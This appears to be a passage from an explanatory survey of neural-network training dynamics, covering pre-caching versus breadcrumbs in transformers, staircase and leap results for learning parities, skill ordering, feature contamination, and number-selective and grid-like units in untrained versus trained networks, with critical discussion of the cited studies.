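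The effect was much larger for multiplication than for prose. Wu and colleagues trained the GPT-2 architecture on products of numbers with up to five digits, padded with zeros to a fixed length. Padding to ten digits instead of five improved the normal network, which then got 99% of the products of two five-digit numbers right. The same change cut the myopic network's accuracy from 39% to 5%. A padding zero is trivial to predict, so a normal network can use the computation at that position for something else, but myopic training does not reward this.

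Rofin and colleagues found a far larger gap in language. They trained four-layer networks on 64-token excerpts from children's stories that GPT-4 had written in simple words. The average loss was 2.53 nats with normal training and 3.29 with myopic training, a gap of 0.76 that is more than six times the gap for GPT-2. Myopic training lowered the geometric mean probability of the correct token from about 8.0% to 3.7%.

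Myopic training barely weakened most of the features they examined. They looked at ten common parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, and ten common grammatical relations, such as the subject of a verb. Probes recovered these about as well from the myopic networks as from the normal ones, and in every layer the direct influence on them was larger than the pre-cached influence. This makes sense because a word's grammatical role strongly affects which word can follow it.

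The results differed for one other feature, how far through the original story each token came. Each excerpt began at a random point in a story. In the two middle layers, pre-caching contributed more to this feature than the direct part did, and its contribution began only partway through training. A network must presumably gather clues from many tokens to judge whether a story is just starting or about to end. Rofin and colleagues conclude that networks need pre-caching for coherent text but not for simple syntax. Their evidence about syntax is good, but for coherence they rely on the difference in loss, which could have other sources. The features they tested don't account for most of that difference.

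The two gaps, 0.12 and 0.76, are hard to reconcile. Size can't explain the difference, because the children's-story networks were much smaller than GPT-2 and, judging by the Pythia results, should have had the smaller gap. The training texts also differed, as did the length of training, which was 1,000 steps for the story networks and about 9,000 for GPT-2.

Another likely reason is that the two teams blocked the gradient at different points. When a token attends to an earlier one, it uses two vectors, a key and a value, which the network computes from the earlier token's activity with two sets of weights. Wu and colleagues block the gradient at the input to this calculation, so the loss at the later token can still train the key and value weights to extract useful information from the earlier activity, although it can't change the activity itself. Rofin and colleagues describe blocking the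 gradient at the output. Their key and value weights then learn only from each token's attention to itself, which makes it much harder for the network to learn what to extract from earlier tokens.

If so, the larger figure overstates the effect of losing pre-caching alone, because it includes some damage to ordinary reading. Rofin and colleagues report no run with the looser version, so we don't know how much of the 0.76 comes from that damage. The GPT-2 figure is probably a better guide to how much pre-caching helps a small network on ordinary prose.

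### Whether the two jobs compete

In the one-weight example, the gradient from the second position worsened a prediction at the first. The same could happen in a language model, since the activity at each token serves both the present prediction and later ones. Wu and colleagues estimated how much preparing for later tokens worsens GPT-2's present predictions. They trained a second network that read its earlier activity from a normal network that had already been trained, so it didn't need to prepare anything for later. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 below the normal network's. They also found, in a Pythia model with 410 million weights, that the gradient from each position's own prediction stayed larger than the gradient from later predictions throughout training.

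In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) changed the architecture to separate predicting the next token from storing information for later ones. They insert an extra token after every input token, and the network makes its prediction there. Later tokens can read the activity at these extra positions for only 64 tokens, but they can always read the activity at the input tokens, which can therefore specialise in storing information. In networks of five sizes, from 53 million to 1.7 billion weights, this lowered the loss by 0.042 to 0.068 nats, most in the largest network.

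The extra tokens also nearly double the computation for each word in the larger networks. Monea and colleagues therefore built a control with the same extra tokens, in which the same activations had to do both jobs. The separated design beat this control by only about 0.02 nats at all five sizes. So most of the gain in the larger networks, and all of its growth with size, seems to come from the extra computation rather than from separation.

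*Almost Free State Prediction Separation* (Langford, Godey and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with a network of about a billion weights, reports a similar effect. Separating the two jobs gave a loss 0.028 nats lower than an ordinary network's when both trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The advantage shrank to 0.005 when the ordinary network could use the same machine time to train on more text. Introducing the separation only for the last quarter of training raised the advantage to 0.013. The two jobs do seem to interfere with each other, but the effect is small in networks of this size, so a transformer apparently has enough room for both most of the time.

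### Features in a larger model

For Gemma 2, an open Google model with about 2 billion weights in the version they used, Rofin and colleagues could not repeat the training. They worked instead from the finished model and a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activity down into thousands of features of which only a few are active at a time. For each feature they found texts where it was strongly active, set it to zero at one token, and recorded how the model's predictions changed over the following tokens. Each feature then gets a score:

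$$Q = \frac{\sum_{j>i+1} d_j}{d_{i+1}}$$

Here $i$ is the position of the intervention and $d_j$ measures how much the prediction of token $j$ changed. A feature with a low $Q$ mainly affects the next token, and one with a high $Q$ mainly affects later ones. Under some simplifying assumptions, $Q$ provably approximates the ratio of pre-cached to direct influence close to the final weights. It does not show how the feature first arose.

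They scored 14,565 features. The highest score, about 13,700, went to a feature for programming terms such as those in class and method definitions, and the lowest, 0.002, to one for web-page code that loads scripts and stylesheets. Nine of the ten highest-scoring features concern software, as do at least six of the ten lowest. A feature for the article "An" also scored very low, which makes sense because "An" tightly restricts the next word but has little effect on later ones.

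To test the pattern across all the features, the team used a language model to separate features whose automatically generated descriptions were about code, mathematics or text structure from the rest. Scores in the first group were more spread out, typically differing from the middle by a factor of about 5, compared with about 3.4 for the other features. Adding high-scoring features to the model's activity as it wrote made it produce more code and punctuation, but adding low-scoring features did not.

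Rofin and colleagues suggest that code calls for pre-caching because a model has to track its formal structure, such as which parts of a program are nested inside others. This is plausible, but the most extreme scores may have a different cause. The next token in code is often almost certain, so removing a feature can barely change its probability. The denominator of $Q$ is then tiny, which makes $Q$ enormous even if the effect on later tokens is modest.

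### Look-ahead without pre-caching

Language models' activity contains some information about tokens further ahead. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026), probes predicted later tokens from a model's activity while it wrote out its reasoning. The probes' five best guesses included the correct token more than half the time for the next two steps. Beyond that, the probes did well only on tasks whose reasoning followed a regular pattern.

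*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) likewise found that the range depends on the task. On strings from an artificial grammar, the model's activity during the prompt was related mainly to its activity at the first few tokens it generated. On path-finding problems, the relation stayed as strong or grew stronger at later tokens. Neither result can distinguish pre-caching from breadcrumbs, because both show what information the activity contains, not why training put it there.

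Rofin and colleagues used their scores for Gemma 2 to address this. They trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places beyond the next one from the model's activity at a single token. They then estimated how much each map relied on each feature by measuring how close the feature's direction was to the map's main input directions. At every distance, this reliance correlated negatively with the feature's $Q$, whereas the maps should have relied most on high-$Q$ features if look-ahead came mainly from pre-caching. Features that mattered for the immediate next token contributed more to look-ahead than pre-cached ones.

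The breadcrumbs hypothesis predicts this result. Nearby tokens usually belong to the same sentence and subject, so a feature that helps predict the next token tends to help predict the ones after it. A probe can therefore read a later word from the model's activity even if training never shaped that activity to help predict that word. Rofin and colleagues call the result strong evidence that breadcrumbs explain look-ahead.

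It is much weaker evidence against pre-caching itself, because a pre-cached feature need not reveal any particular future token. In Conditioned Majority, the mark on a letter that follows an A does little by itself to predict how the sequence will continue. The network can compute the answer only after comparing all the marked letters. A linear map applied to one token's activity would gain little from the mark, but without it the network fails about a quarter of the time. Pre-caching should matter most for intermediate results like this, which a search for predictable future words will tend to miss.

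## Do easy skills serve as steps to harder ones?

Frydenlund's path-finding networks learned a backward search only when their training problems contained shorter versions of it. Gradient descent often needs easier problems like these because it follows only the local slope of the loss. A skill that would greatly lower the loss once complete may barely lower it when a network has just begun to learn it. Learning something easier first can change the slope so that gradient descent can learn the harder skill.

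Theorists study this with a small artificial task. Each input is a list of $d$ random signs, +1 or −1, and the target depends on only a few of them. The network has to discover which ones. Compare two targets:

$$A = x_1x_2x_3x_4$$

$$B = x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 + x_1x_2x_3x_4$$

According to Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, gradient descent learns B far faster than A, even though both depend on the same four signs and B looks harder because it contains A as its last term. Ignoring constant factors, with 100 inputs B takes about a hundred steps and A takes about a million.

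### How one term exposes the next

Take a network with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs, $w\cdot x$, and passes it through a smooth nonlinear function $\sigma$. The output is a weighted sum of the units, and the loss is half the squared difference between the output and the target $f$. At the start the output is close to zero, so the slope for a unit's weight $w_i$ is proportional to

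$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)\,\sigma'(w\cdot x)\,x_i\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all inputs and $\sigma'$ is the slope of $\sigma$.

If the target contains the term $x_1$, that term contributes the average of $x_1 \cdot x_1\sigma'(w\cdot x)$ to the slope for $w_1$. Since $x_1 \cdot x_1 = 1$, this is the average of $\sigma'$, which is not small, so gradient descent finds $x_1$ at once. The term $x_1x_2$ contributes the average of $x_1\sigma'(w\cdot x)$ to the slope for $w_2$. This average depends on how strongly the unit already responds to $x_1$, and for small weights it is roughly proportional to $w_1$. Weights typically start at a size of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.1 for 100 inputs. The table gives the rough size of each slope.

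| Term in the target | Slope for the newest weight | At the start | Once the earlier weights have grown |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | constant | 1 | 1 |
| $x_1x_2$ | $w_1$ | 0.1 | about 1 |
| $x_1x_2x_3$ | $w_1w_2$ | 0.01 | about 1 |
| $x_1x_2x_3x_4$ | $w_1w_2w_3$ | 0.001 | about 1 |

With target B, each weight that grows makes the slope steeper for the next one. With target A, all four weights start on a slope of about 0.001, and no easier term helps them grow.

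If each step uses a single random example, noise also hides a slope this small, so the steps must be very short. A rough calculation shows where the million comes from. Four equal weights that grow at a rate of $w^3$ need about 50 units of time to get from 0.1 to 1. The proof by Abbe and colleagues uses steps of about $1/d^2$, or a ten-thousandth of a unit, ignoring logarithmic factors, so 50 units take about half a million steps.

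Turnbull, Ottlik and Simon (2026), in *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs*, reduce the process to a few numbers. For the target $x_1 + x_1x_2$, with inputs scaled to a standard size, their simplified loss is

$$L = \tfrac12\left(1 - c_1a_1b_1\right)^2 + \tfrac12\left(1 - c_2a_1a_2b_2\right)^2$$

Here $a_1$ and $a_2$ measure how strongly the first layer passes on the two inputs, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the output weights for the two terms, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. The strength $a_1$ appears in both brackets, so as it grows to fit the first term, it steepens the slopes for $a_2$ and $b_2$. The equations predict a loss that falls in stages, and real one-hidden-layer networks roughly followed the predicted curves for targets of up to three terms. Turnbull and colleagues did not derive the equations rigorously from the network, and were surprised that they fitted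 so well.

### Staircases and leaps

In *The merged-staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022) worked out which targets a network can learn from a number of examples proportional to $d$. Any function of a list of signs is a weighted sum of products like those above. The function has the merged-staircase property if its products can be ordered so that each contains at most one variable that has not appeared before.

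Target B has this property and target A does not. TheKaTeX-style target $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$ also lacks it, because $x_3$ and $x_4$ first appear in the same term. But $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_1x_2x_3x_4$ has it, even though it contains no products of two or three variables. The easy terms here help the network find which inputs matter, and they need not be intermediate steps in the harder calculation.

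The leap of a function extends this idea. It is the smallest $k$ for which the products can be ordered so that none adds more than $k$ new variables. B has leap 1 and A has leap 4. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a function of leap $k$ takes about

$$d^{\max(k-1,\,1)}$$

steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. A partial staircase can therefore help a great deal. Adding just $x_1x_2$ to target A lowers its leap to 2 and the estimate from $d^3$ steps to $d$. Methods that fit a fixed set of features gain nothing from the extra terms. They need at least about $d^4$ examples for either A or B, because they cannot use what they have learned from one term to build a better feature for the next.

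Both results assume that the inputs are independent and random, and that the target depends on a fixed number of them however large $d$ becomes. The 2022 theorem covers very wide networks with one hidden layer. Its condition is necessary but not quite sufficient, because some specially balanced targets meet it and still can't be learned this fast. The formula for leaps is a conjecture about ordinary training of fully connected networks. The 2023 proof covers a family of targets with normally distributed inputs, when the two layers are trained one after the other and the weights are kept within bounds.

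In experiments, ordinary training showed the predicted pattern. One network learned a target with four terms, which contained 1, 5, 9 and 14 of 100 variables. Each term included all the variables of the one before it. The network's loss fell in four stages, with long plateaus between them. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) describes a similar order for a target that is itself a tiny network of two units. The paper traces the first stage to a direction midway between the units, which has leap 1, and the second to a direction separating them, which has leap 2.

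Deeper networks can learn much longer staircases, in which each step builds on the last. In *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, Ren, Wang and Lee (2026) study targets whose terms are products of pairs of inputs, then of fours, then of eights, up to the product of all $d$. Each layer can multiply features from the layer below, so the number of layers needed grows only with the logarithm of $d$. They prove that a network of this depth can learn these targets efficiently, and that networks with a fixed number of layers can't even approximate them if their width and weights are limited. Their training method builds the network one layer at a time and differs from ordinary gradient descent, so the proof does not show that standard training would find the same hierarchy.

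### Progress behind a flat loss

Target A is a sparse parity, which means its value depends only on whether the number of −1s among a few relevant inputs is even or odd. Using only some of those inputs doesn't improve predictions, so a network that multiplies three of the four relevant inputs does no better than one that guesses.

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) found in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that networks with many different architectures can learn parities anyway. They used 10, 20 or 30 inputs, of which two, three or four were relevant. For every combination, at least a fifth of the runs with a suitable learning rate reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps. The loss typically stayed flat for a long time and then fell abruptly.

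In a million runs, none succeeded near the start, which suggests that gradient descent doesn't produce such a curve by wandering at random until it happens on the answer. A random search would sometimes get lucky early. How long a run took depended mostly on its starting weights and much less on which random examples it saw. If the search were random, making the network wider would amount to running more searches in parallel, but extra width helped only up to a point.

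Barak and colleagues found a better explanation in the slopes of the loss at the start of training. They use a unit that outputs its weighted sum when this is positive and zero otherwise, and a loss that is lower when the output agrees with the target. Suppose the unit has five inputs, all its weights equal 1, and its target is the parity $x_1x_2$. The average slope is −3/16 for each of the two relevant weights and +1/16 for each of the other three. Gradient descent therefore raises the relevant weights and slightly lowers the rest, although the unit can't yet compute the parity. With more inputs, the difference between the slopes shrinks, and it takes more examples to detect it above the noise.

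So the relevant weights grow steadily while the loss barely changes. Barak and colleagues tracked this hidden progress by measuring the largest change in any weight since training began, and found that it rose throughout the plateau. They also proved that an idealised network that multiplies several weighted sums spends almost all of its training time with an error above 49% when there are at least three relevant inputs and many irrelevant ones.

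Gradient descent can learn a hard function without an easier one to build on, but the training required rises steeply with the number of relevant inputs. The experiments cover only small cases, and on the larger inputs among them, the number of steps grew faster than the initial trend implied. Easier components therefore matter more for skills that combine many parts.

### The order of skills in algebra

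*In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) followed a richer set of skills in a transformer trained to predict the next token. Each training sequence listed up to 200 facts about finite groups. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third, such as the hours on a clock under addition. Each sequence assigned letters to the elements at random, so the network had to work out from the earlier facts what each letter meant.

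Suppose a sequence about a group of three elements contains the facts "aa = b" and "ab = c", and the next fact begins "ac =". In a group, combining a with different elements gives different results. That rules out b and c, so the answer is a. Todd and colleagues call this strategy cancellation. It requires the network to identify which letters belong to the group, a skill they call closure.

The main network had four layers, and it answered almost perfectly given enough facts, even when it could not copy the answer from earlier in the sequence. Across training runs, its skills appeared in the same order:

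1. It learned where the equals signs and commas go.
2. It learned closure. Around the same time, it began to favour the two letters in the question as possible answers.
3. It learned to copy the answer from an identical earlier fact, and then from one with the two letters swapped.
4. It gradually learned cancellation, and how to recognise the identity element, which leaves every other element unchanged.
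5. Last, it partly learned to chain facts together using associativity, with about 60% accuracy on questions designed to test this.

Todd and colleagues suggest that the skills in the fourth stage build on copying, and there is some evidence of shared parts. One attention head did most of the copying, in both its forms. Inserting this head's activity from a sequence with a copyable answer into a sequence without one raised the probability of the copied letter by 0.91 on average. The same head also lowered the probability of the identity element when that element appeared in a question.

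But a network might learn copying first simply because it lowers the loss on more questions, even if no later skill depends on it. Copying an identical fact could answer about 68% of the training questions, averaged over sequence lengths, and copying a swapped fact could answer another 12%. Identity, cancellation and associativity together added only about 10%.

*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) shows that the order in which networks learn skills can depend strongly on how often each one appears in training. In the paper's task, the answer to a "parent" problem is a parity, and the answer to its "child" combines that parity with a second one. When the children appeared 1.1 times as often as the parents, networks learned the parents first. When the children appeared five times as often, networks learned most of the children first,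 apparently by a more direct route. The functions were the same in both cases, so the fact that networks learned the parents first in one case does not show that they had to do so to learn the children.

### Taking the easier skill away

A better test is to remove the easier skill and see whether the network still learns the harder one. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) did this with parities in *On the creation of narrow AI*. Each input had 64 task bits and four control bits that selected which problem to solve. Each of the four easy problems was to compute the parity of a different set of four task bits. The hard problem was to compute the parity of all 16 of those bits.

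When training included the easy problems, 27 of 40 networks with two hidden layers learned the hard one, most of them within 200 million examples. None of the 40 trained on only the hard problem learned it, even after two billion examples. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the first hidden layer computes the four small parities and the second combines them. But the easy problems also helped networks with a single hidden layer, though these learned more slowly, so combining small parities can't be the whole explanation. Some of the benefit may come from learning which bits matter, as in the targets that go from single variables directly to a product of four.

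Distillation, which trains a student network to reproduce a teacher's outputs, can also supply or withhold information about which inputs matter. In *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum*, Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a large teacher on a parity of six out of 100 inputs and saved copies of it during training. While the teacher's accuracy was rising sharply, its answers correlated with the individual relevant inputs. These correlations faded once it had mastered the task. A much smaller student learned the parity if it trained first on a copy from the middle of this rise and then on the finished teacher. Copies from the beginning or end of the rise did not help enough. The middle copy was more useful, despite being less accurate than the finished teacher, because its mistakes revealed which inputs to look at.

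Both experiments use artificial tasks in which the harder problem is extremely difficult to learn alone. Michaud and colleagues call their own task "fairly contrived" and point out that in many fields developers can train good specialised models on narrow data.

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) ran the closest test on ordinary language in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*. They trained BERT, a transformer that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. Early in training, some of its attention heads abruptly began to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Soon afterwards, the model became much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

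Chen and colleagues then added a penalty to the loss that discouraged this kind of attention. After 100,000 steps, accuracy on the grammar test was 67%, compared with 74% with normal training and 50% for guessing. Grammatical attention helps, but the model learned a good deal of grammar without it. Because the penalty stayed on until the end, this comparison can't separate how much such attention helps the model learn from how much it helps the finished model.

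Chen and colleagues got better evidence about timing by removing the penalty partway through training. When they removed it after the first 3,000 steps, the grammatical attention still developed, and accuracy was 75%, no worse than normal. When they kept it much longer, grammatical attention never rose suddenly, even after they removed the penalty. By then the model had learned another way to predict the hidden words.

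## Can a network learn features that have nothing to do with its task?

Training can build features that carry no useful information about the task, as well as easier skills that help a network learn harder ones. The clearest explanation is feature contamination, which Zhang and colleagues proved occurs in classifiers whose inputs contain a background unrelated to the correct label. Other features that look like by-products of training existed before it started or came from a designer's choice, and telling these cases apart takes careful controls.

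### How a background feature gets in

In the mathematical model, each input is a weighted sum of perpendicular directions $m_j$, one for each feature:

$$x = \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{core}} y\,z_j\,m_j \;+ \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{background}} z_j\,m_j$$

The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and each $z_j$ is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The label sets the sign of every core feature and has no effect on the background features. The inputs could be photographs of cats and dogs, with equally varied lighting in both.

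The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero unless their weighted sum is positive. Some units push the network's answer towards +1 and others towards −1. Take a unit that pushes towards +1. As long as the examples still incur a loss, gradient descent changes its weight on background feature $j$ in proportion to

$$\mathbb{E}\left[y\,s(x)\,z_j\right]$$

where $s(x)$ is 1 if the unit is active on input $x$ and 0 if it is not.

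Suppose $z_j$ averages 0.5, and the unit is active on every positive example and no negative one. Positive examples make up half the data, so they contribute 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the negative examples contribute nothing to cancel this. A linear unit also passes on negative values, so $s(x)$ is 1 for every input and the two classes' contributions cancel.

| Unit | From positive examples | From negative examples | Average update |
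|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | +0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Linear | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |

The unit becomes this one-sided by learning the core features. For a core feature, $y$ appears twice in the formula and drops out, which leaves the average of $s(x)\,z_j$. This average is never negative, so the unit's weights on the core features grow. As they grow, the unit fires more on positive examples and less on negative ones. Once it fires only on positive examples, a core feature that averages 0.5 also gets an update of 0.25. From then on, the background weights grow as fast as the core weights.

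Zhang and colleagues prove that this happens in a constant fraction of the units, even with weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step. In a linear network, the background weights stay about as small as their random starting values.

The update lowers the training loss. Background features are never negative during training, so a larger weight on them raises the unit's output on positive examples, much as adding a constant would. If the background feature in the example averaged zero, the update would be zero too. Only the background's average level helps reduce the loss, but the network's units also end up responding to how the background varies between examples.

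This does little harm until the background changes. Suppose a unit has a weight of 1 on one core feature and 1 on one background feature. If both features have a strength of 0.5, the weighted sum is 1. If the background feature drops to −0.5, the sum is 0 and the unit becomes inactive, even though the core feature hasn't changed. The proof uses a severe shift, in which all the background features change sign at once, moving from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0. The trained network then has a large loss, although its loss on inputs like those in training is close to zero.

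### Evidence from deep networks

In simulations, Zhang and colleagues found the same effect with other activation functions, other versions of gradient descent and more complicated relationships between the core features and the label. To test a deeper network, they took CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, and padded the images with red pixels unrelated to the category. When visualised, the features a network learned from the padded images differed clearly in colour from those learned from the originals. This is fairly direct evidence, but it is only visual and doesn't show how much the red pixels affected the network's answers.

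Their largest experiment examined how much worse networks do when the background changes. It used distillation, which can pass on traits not mentioned in the training examples, to give networks good features directly. The teachers were six pre-trained models, including versions of CLIP, an image model that does unusually well on unfamiliar kinds of picture. Each student had the same architecture as its teacher and learned to reproduce the teacher's internal representation of each training image. The students did about as well as the teachers on familiar kinds of image, but on five sets of unfamiliar images based on the ImageNet collection, they had only about half the teachers' advantage over ordinary models. They did even worse on wildlife photographs and on a mixture of drawings and other styles.

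Zhang and colleagues argue that misleading correlations can't explain this gap, since the students copied representations that contained the same correlations. They also found signs of the mechanism their proof describes. Units in the students responded far more selectively to particular classes than units in random networks did, and this selectivity dropped on unfamiliar images.

But a simpler explanation is possible. The students had to match their teachers only on the training images, and many different functions do that. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) point out more generally in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* that infinitely many processes can fit the same range of training data equally well and still diverge outside it. A student could therefore copy its teacher closely in training and differ elsewhere, with or without contamination. The distillation experiment doesn't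 distinguish between the two explanations.

Zhang and colleagues conjecture that pre-training on diverse data leaves the background features in place but makes the network represent them linearly, so that they interfere less with the core features. Their evidence for this is only preliminary.

Irrelevant inputs can also disturb a network that has already learned its task. In *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (2025), a network received a position on a circle along with many noisy inputs, and learned to output the position almost perfectly. Each hidden unit responded to one part of the circle. As training continued, the units kept changing which part they responded to, and they changed faster when the noise was stronger.

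### What training does to features it does not need

Feature contamination suggests that irrelevant features build up during training, but Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found that such features mostly fade. They generated images of ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours, and trained two standard image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to classify the images by just one of these properties. They then fitted linear probes to decode all three. The probes decoded the target property more accurately after training than before, unless they could already decode it perfectly. They decoded the other two properties less accurately than in the untrained network, but still better than chance.

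The untrained networks had set a high baseline. Probes could read colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet with random weights. Another set of images showed large letters made up of small copies of a different letter. Probes on the same untrained layer identified the large letter and the small letter each with more than 60% accuracy, where guessing would give 4.3%. A random network passes on much of the detail in its input, which training can then remove.

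This is compatible with the proof of feature contamination because Hermann and Lampinen measured how accurately a probe could read a feature from a whole layer, while Zhang and colleagues measured how strongly the units' weights pointed towards it. Individual units can start responding to the background while the layer as a whole loses detail about it.

Training sometimes suppressed useful features too. When shape and colour both predicted the label perfectly, the networks mostly encoded colour, and in some layers of AlexNet shape became harder to read than before training. Hermann and Lampinen found that a simpler network favoured an easy feature that predicted the label correctly 80% of the time over a harder one that did so 90% of the time. In each case, the favoured feature was the one that probes could read more easily in the untrained network. A suppressed feature may still be recoverable,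 as *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) shows for a small autoencoder.

Even among features that the task requires, how strongly a network represents a feature is a poor guide to the feature's importance. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report two facts about a list of 32 bits: the value of one bit, and whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks got both right on new inputs, but the single bit accounted for far more of the variation in the last hidden layer. Its share kept growing long after the networks had learned to report it, especially while they were learning whether the sum was odd.

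Teaching the parity first narrowed this gap but did not close it. Features present in 10% of the examples also accounted for less variation than equally difficult ones present in half of them, and in transformers, features that came earlier in the output tended to account for more. The bias towards easy features had exceptions. When Lampinen and colleagues trained plain convolutional networks and ResNets to report the shape, texture and colour of images together, colour was the easiest property for both to learn. The plain networks represented colour most strongly, but the ResNets represented shape most strongly.

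A researcher who looked only at the strongest features of the bit network would find the single bit and could easily miss the parity. *Representation biases* (2025) argues that this makes it harder to understand a network completely, but that a partial understanding is still possible because the easily found features do affect what the network does.

### Number-selective units and the untrained control

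Probes could read letters even from random weights, so to show that training produced a feature, researchers have to run the same analysis on an untrained network with the same architecture as a control. If they compared the trained network only with chance, they would credit training with information that was there before it began. *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations* (2026) explains that in certain very wide networks, training barely changes the hidden features, which essentially come from the random starting weights.

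Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, trained a network to sort 1.2 million photographs into 1,000 categories, then gave it 336 images containing between 1 and 30 dots or other small shapes. The images came in three styles that controlled for size, spacing and outline. They counted a unit as number-selective if its response depended significantly on the number of items, but not on the style or on the interaction between number and style.

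Of the 37,632 units in the last layer, 9.6% passed. Each responded most to one number and progressively less to numbers further away, much like neurons in monkeys' brains. A small classifier that used only these units was 81% accurate at telling whether two new images contained the same number of items, compared with 50% for guessing. The photographs came with no labels for number, so the network seemed to have developed a sense of number from learning to recognise objects.

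Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, ran the same test on a network with random weights, and 12.8% of the units passed. When they repeated it on a trained network with 20 images for each combination of number and style, instead of seven, the share of units that passed fell to about 2%. With 80 images, it fell to zero. They concluded that the number-selective units were an artefact of testing a huge number of units with too few images.

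This goes too far, because only about 1% of units should pass by chance at the threshold that Nasr and colleagues used. Adding images also makes the test stricter, because the test excludes any unit with a detectable response to style, and more images reveal smaller responses. The fall to zero most likely means that no unit responds only to number, not that none responds to number at all. Units can pass the stricter test, as about 60% did in a network that Zhang and Wu trained specifically to recognise numbers. Their result for random weights matters more, because it means that such units can appear in a network that hasn't learned about objects.

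A team at the Korean university KAIST reached the same conclusion and proposed a mechanism, which KAIST Breakthroughs' *Emergence of number sense in untrained neural networks* (2021) summarises. In the earlier layers of a random network, some units respond more as the number of dots rises, and others respond less. A later unit that combines input from both kinds can respond most to a number in between. *A visual sense of number emerges from divisive normalization* likewise points to the network's design, in which repeated convolution and pooling may even out differences in the size and spacing of the dots. Researchers have also found units selective for faces in an untrained network, according to *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks*.

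For an early account of the KAIST work, *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks* (2020), Jang, Kim and colleagues made their "untrained" control network by shuffling the weights of a trained one. Shuffling destroys the arrangement of the weights but keeps the range of values that training gave them. That range can't explain the result, though, because the network that Zhang and Wu tested had never been trained.

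Two members of the original team replied in *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* (Nasr and Nieder, 2021). Using images with zero to four dots, they found that 16.9% of the units were number-selective before training and 10.5% after, but the untrained units mostly responded to zero or four dots, and their average responses were about eight times as variable. Nasr and Nieder concluded that training makes the representation of number more mature. They used 40 images for each combination of number and style, so the units did not disappear with a larger sample. But they also added noise to the network's activity, which makes small responses to style harder to detect.

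Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, compared AlexNet before and after training on photographs. Training made almost no difference on two measures. The share of number-selective units fell from 7.7% to 5.7%, and a linear classifier that read the network's activity could tell which of two images had more dots with 84.5% accuracy before training and 85.4% after.

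Training made more difference when number conflicted with proportion. An image with three white dots out of four has a higher proportion of white than one with six out of twelve, but fewer white dots. On pairs like this, a classifier picking the higher proportion was right 49.9% of the time when reading the untrained network and 60.6% when reading the trained one. In all 12 architectures that Cho and colleagues tested, training brought the directions encoding number and proportion closer to perpendicular. The same happened in networks trained on photographs without category labels.

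They then changed the angle between these directions in the trained networks. When the angle was smaller, removing the directions for one quantity made the other harder to read, though with nothing removed, each could be read about as accurately as before. Sensitivity to number therefore comes largely from the architecture, and training on photographs helps separate number from other quantities. Counting number-selective units would not show this, so the comparison with an untrained network also has to test what the features can be used for.

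### Grid-like units and the designer's choices

Comparing a trained network with an untrained one can't reveal that the designer built a feature into the training setup, because such a feature also appears only after training. Critics raise this objection to work on grid cells, which are brain cells that fire when an animal is at any of a set of points forming a regular hexagonal pattern across the floor. Neuroscientists think these cells help with path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's movements.

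In 2018, *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks* reported units with similar grid-like patterns in artificial networks that had learned to track their position, and another team found them too. This suggested that the task itself produces the pattern.

Schaeffer and colleagues challenged this in 2022. *Grid cells and their potential application in AI* (2022) recounts that they tested hundreds of path-integrating networks and found that most formed no grid cells. Grids depended on particular training settings and on a particular form of target. In many such experiments, the network has to output the activity of simulated place cells instead of a pair of coordinates. Each place cell responds to one location, and the designer chooses the shape of that response. The shape that produced grids was a difference of Gaussians, a narrow bump minus a wider one,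 which leaves a peak with a dip around it. That shape favours patterns that repeat at a certain spacing, so the target may have supplied much of the regularity that researchers credited to the task.

*Grid cells and their potential application in AI* reports an attempt to reproduce one of the 2018 findings, which showed that the result can be sensitive to batch size. Training with the original ten examples per step produced grid patterns, but any larger batch produced far fewer.

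Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, found grid-like units in networks that navigate by vision and, given suitable training settings, even in networks that do non-spatial tasks. They took this as evidence that a grid is an effective code for many purposes. The finding also weakens the case that path integration explains the grids, since similar patterns appeared without it.

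Some researchers responded by looking for less tailored assumptions. *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023) gets hexagonal patterns by building a general normalisation rule into the network instead of adding a term to the loss. The rule is simpler than a hand-made target, but the designer still chooses it.
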